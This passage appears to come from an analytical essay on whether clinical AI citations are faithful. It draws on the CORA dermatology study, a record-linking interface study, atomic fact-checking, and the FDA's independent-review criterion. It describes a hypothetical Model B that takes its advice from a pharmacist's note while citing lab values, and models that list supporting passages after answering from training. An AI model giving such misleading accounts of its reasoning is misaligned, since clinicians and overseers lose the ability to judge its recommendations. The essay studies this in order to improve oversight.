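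The ladder answer would do well on most citation tests, because the cited reports exist and, as altered, support the answer, and the model could hardly have got it from anywhere else. Mo and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean following the supplied text, and by that definition the model was faithful. Some readers may think it behaved correctly, since the question asked what the studies showed. The researchers acknowledge there is no obvious place to draw the line, but point out that a clinician would question such evidence.

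These findings are consistent with the exam studies. A model may have learned the answer to an exam question in training, so deleting a fact makes little difference, but it needs the report to tell what a trial of a ladder found. Clinical decision support combines the two situations, because a model must get a patient's INR from the record but may have learned in training what to do about a high one. If someone had entered another patient's INR by mistake, a model that relied on it and cited it would be faithful and still give dangerous advice.

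The nine models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of OLMo 3, all released in 2025, along with older versions of Llama and Qwen and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. Newer models may be more cautious, but neither size nor medical training made a clear difference among these nine. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag implausible or dangerous evidence and passed its warnings to two of the smaller models. Both became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the evidence.

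## What clinicians do with the citations they are shown

A clinician can open a citation to check the recommendation beside it, or treat it as a sign of how the model works and use that to decide how far to trust the model. Checking requires only that the cited text supports the recommendation, while judging the model also requires that the model relied on that text. People who see citations as a way to check recommendations therefore have less reason to worry about faithfulness than those who see them as a reason to trust the model.

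### The checking view and the trust view

The case for the checking view is that the doctor who signs an order is responsible for it, and whether the order is right depends on the patient's condition. If the INR is 4.8, withholding warfarin is sound whether the model worked from that value or copied the pharmacist. Doctors already check each other's conclusions this way. A senior doctor may recognize a disease at a glance and then point to the test results that confirm it, and a junior doctor can check those results without knowing what prompted the diagnosis. A clinician can also tell whether the cited evidence supports an order by reading it, whereas testing whether the model relied on that evidence requires rerunning the model on altered notes, which nobody has time to do on a ward round.

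The trust view starts from the fact that clinicians don't check everything. Participants in the interface study by Parambath and colleagues wanted to verify only some statements, mainly important or unexpected ones. A clinician who confirms a few citations and relies on the rest assumes that the model handles the whole record the same way. Model B, which copies the pharmacist's advice but cites the INR values, would pass all of these checks, and the clinician would have no warning that its advice might be unreliable when the pharmacist's entry was missing.

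A defender of the checking view can reply that a hospital should find this out by measuring the model's accuracy over many patients, including some with no pharmacist's entry, rather than by spot checks. Faithful citations also wouldn't make an inaccurate model safe.

But an accuracy figure is an average, so it doesn't show which patients the model will get wrong. Testing reveals a failure only if the test patients include the situation that causes it, and a hospital may not know what that situation is until someone finds out what the model relies on. Reading the evidence a system selects may also be a weak check, since the endocrinologists who reviewed Cedar's explanations repeated most of its errors.

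*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option, so that a clinician can approve, change or reject a proposed order. The paper also suggests removing results from the chart to see which findings the agent relied on when no guideline specifies the decisive ones. The evaluation was retrospective, so it leaves open how clinicians would use the record.

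### CORA: 46 physicians and 736 decisions

The best evidence on how citations relate to doctors' decisions comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches a library, answers a question and lists the passages it used. CORA cites medical literature, not patient records. In the physician study, the library was 72 European clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and the questions came from medical exam collections.

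The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries, most of them experienced dermatologists. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

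The researchers asked participants to rate support separately from whether CORA's answer seemed right. They highlighted relevant sentences in each passage, and they hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right:

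| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before | Physician right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. This doesn't show that physicians should do so, because the selection of questions favored CORA. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions in the original collection for which CORA's search program classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

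The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations and no group had a second chance to think without CORA's help. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

When physicians had first answered wrongly, they reached the right answer in 64.6% of responses if they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23.9% if they judged that none did. Part of this gap arose because CORA was right more often when its citations seemed supportive, in 84% of these cases compared with 70%. Most of it came from the physicians' greater willingness to change their minds, as the left-hand results in this table show. It covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

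| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to. The numbers are small, and the 34.8% of cases in the first group where physicians kept the right answer has a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. Still, the difference between the two groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

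Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians' judgment of the citations was a good guide when they found no support and a bad one when they found some, but the counts are more mixed. Where a citation seemed supportive, physicians gained 93 right answers by switching and lost 15. Where none did, they gained 17 and lost 2, but they also kept 33 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected. Accepting all of CORA's answers in those cases would have gained them 50 and lost them 25, a net gain of 25 instead of 15. Trusting a supportive citation therefore helped on average, and rejecting CORA's answer for lack of one was sometimes too cautious. However, the losses from trusting supportive citations are hard to notice, because a doctor who has just read a supportive passage has little reason to look further.

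It is also unclear whether the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated support after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, regardless of the instructions. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. They propose an experiment that would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

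Physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer in half of the 92 decisions where it was wrong, and in about 81% of those where it was right. Their judgment was therefore some guide to whether CORA was right, but not a dependable one. A source can support a wrong answer, because a textbook can be out of date and a guideline can recommend something other than the exam's preferred answer. A physician who accepts such an answer may therefore have read the source correctly. Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no cited source can truly have supported an incorrect answer.

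These results are a problem for the checking view, because checking is a safeguard only if clinicians notice when a citation fails to justify an answer. They aren't evidence that faithful citations would have helped. If CORA had actually based its answer on a passage it misinterpreted, its citation would have been faithful and might have misled the physicians just as much.

The study also did not test whether CORA relied on its citations. For the physician study, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's open models, and was instructed to use only the supplied passages and list the ones it used. But without any passages, the same model was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the full set of 2,207 questions from which the researchers drew their sample. The model could have answered most of the questions from its training and then listed passages that agreed with its answers.

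Physicians might also treat citations to a patient's record differently from citations to guidelines. A doctor can easily check whether a record contains an INR of 4.8, and already knows that 4.8 is too high. Judging whether a guideline passage settles a treatment question takes more interpretation. But a record may also contain a later result that contradicts the cited one, and a doctor who stops at the citation would miss it. We therefore can't assume that the false-reliance rate in the CORA study applies to record citations.

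### Click-to-inspect summaries

Parambath and colleagues studied citations to patient records, using an interface in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note at the matching line. The 46 participants were medical students, residents and senior doctors from a range of specialties. Each spent about half an hour on a video call reviewing summaries of invented patients. One chart covered an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of outpatient care. Participants thought aloud as they worked and chose which sentences to check.

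Participants liked the interface, giving it an average score of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Asked to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a 9 or 10 and six gave a 6 or below. Participants said it saved them from scrolling through whole notes and let them check the statements that mattered without losing their place. One said that seeing the exact line made it "much easier to trust the summary".

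That comment fits both the trust view and the checking view, and the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The researchers did not measure how long checking took, whether participants checked correctly or whether they caught unsupported statements. They also had no one use a conventional interface for comparison, so the reported savings are participants' impressions. The researchers suggest that the interface may support "calibrated trust", meaning trust that rises and falls with accuracy, but testing that would require summaries with known errors.

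Each summary sentence links to a single sentence in the note, even if it combines information from several. The researchers report that participants found one location intuitive and sufficient. But a summary of the warfarin note might state that the INR "has stayed high since admission", which a reader can confirm only by checking both readings. The interface would highlight only one, so a reader who relied on it would have confirmed only half of the statement.

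Developers run formative studies like this one to improve a design, so a focus on whether people can use the product is reasonable, but treating the result as evidence that the product makes care safer is less so. The three authors disclose that they all hold shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface, and that two of them founded it. They also state that the study can't determine whether the interface helps clinicians find errors.

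### More trust and better judgment

Another way to make a model's answer easier to check is atomic fact-checking, which divides the answer into single facts and compares each one with source documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to medical questions. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized controlled trial by several of the same researchers, reports that clinicians trusted recommendations more when they came with these checks.

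The method suits long claims that a quotation only partly supports. For the warfarin advice, the separate facts might be that the patient takes warfarin, that the INR was 4.8 and that the usual target is 2 to 3. A clinician can confirm each one quickly. But Model B's advice would split into the same three facts and also pass, because none of them concerns how the model reached its recommendation.

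Higher trust is also an ambiguous result. It is an improvement if clinicians trust good recommendations more without trusting bad ones more. If trust rises equally for both, clinicians will follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. Chanda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. Those participants were not experts, and doctors may be less easily swayed, but the experiment shows that trust alone is a poor measure of whether citations help people judge a model's answers. The same caution applies to other work that aims to increase trust, such as *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), a randomized evaluation of a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of their text.

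Information about a model's overall quality can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a machine-learning model. Physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading disclosures about its quality, yet most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. This is a problem for the argument that hospitals can replace faithful citations with a published track record. A track record can still help a hospital choose software, but doctors may get little more from the record than a general impression that the software was tested.

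### The US rule on independent review

American law gives developers a reason to care about what clinicians can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which takes it outside the device rules that the FDA enforces. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
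2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device and may need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. The current guidance dates from January 29, 2026.

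The FDA recommends much more than citations. The software or its labeling should explain who should use it and for which patients, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and what data they used. The output should flag missing or unexpected input data. The FDA also recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the clinician.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two of the agency's staff, explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth. Even a perfectly faithful citation would not make such software meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician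 would still be unlikely to have time to read it.

### Whether an unfaithful citation would meet the rule

The warfarin tool might be a device for another reason. The FDA reads the third criterion to mean that software should offer options and not a specific treatment directive. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. To isolate the question of faithfulness, suppose that the decision is not urgent and that Model B lists several options for managing warfarin but still takes its preferred option from the pharmacist while citing the INR values.

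A developer could argue that Model B meets the fourth criterion. The statute concerns whether the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and exercise independent judgment. The INR values are a sound medical basis, the clinician can read them, and guidelines explain what to do about them. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software lists treatments for kidney failure and describes how the patient's information matches the criteria in practice guidelines. Model B could produce such a description without having used it to reach its recommendation.

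Other parts of the guidance are harder to reconcile with Model B. The FDA recommends identifying the inputs "used to generate the recommendations" and making clear how the software applied its logic to the patient. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. This software fails the fourth criterion for three reasons taken together: it does not adequately disclose its inputs, the developer gives too little detail about the data behind it, and the clinician has no way to understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

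"Influenced" describes cause and effect, so on a natural reading this calls for faithfulness. If leaving out the influential variables counts against software, naming the wrong ones should count against it at least as much, because the clinician won't know that anything is missing. Listing the whole note as input would disclose the pharmacist's entry but not show that the entry was decisive.

The guidance does not discuss citations that are supported but unfaithful, or ask developers to run deletion tests or anything similar. Arguably, Model B could satisfy a narrow reading of the statute but would fall short of the explanation the FDA recommends. The difference might go unnoticed, because a reviewer who compared Model B's citations with the note would find them accurate and relevant.

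The rule also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The physicians who used CORA had to rate every cited passage before giving a final answer, which is more review than most software requires, but some still changed right answers to wrong ones. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion. It would be better for that testing to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how often clinicians reject them, because a questionnaire about ease of use would not settle the question.
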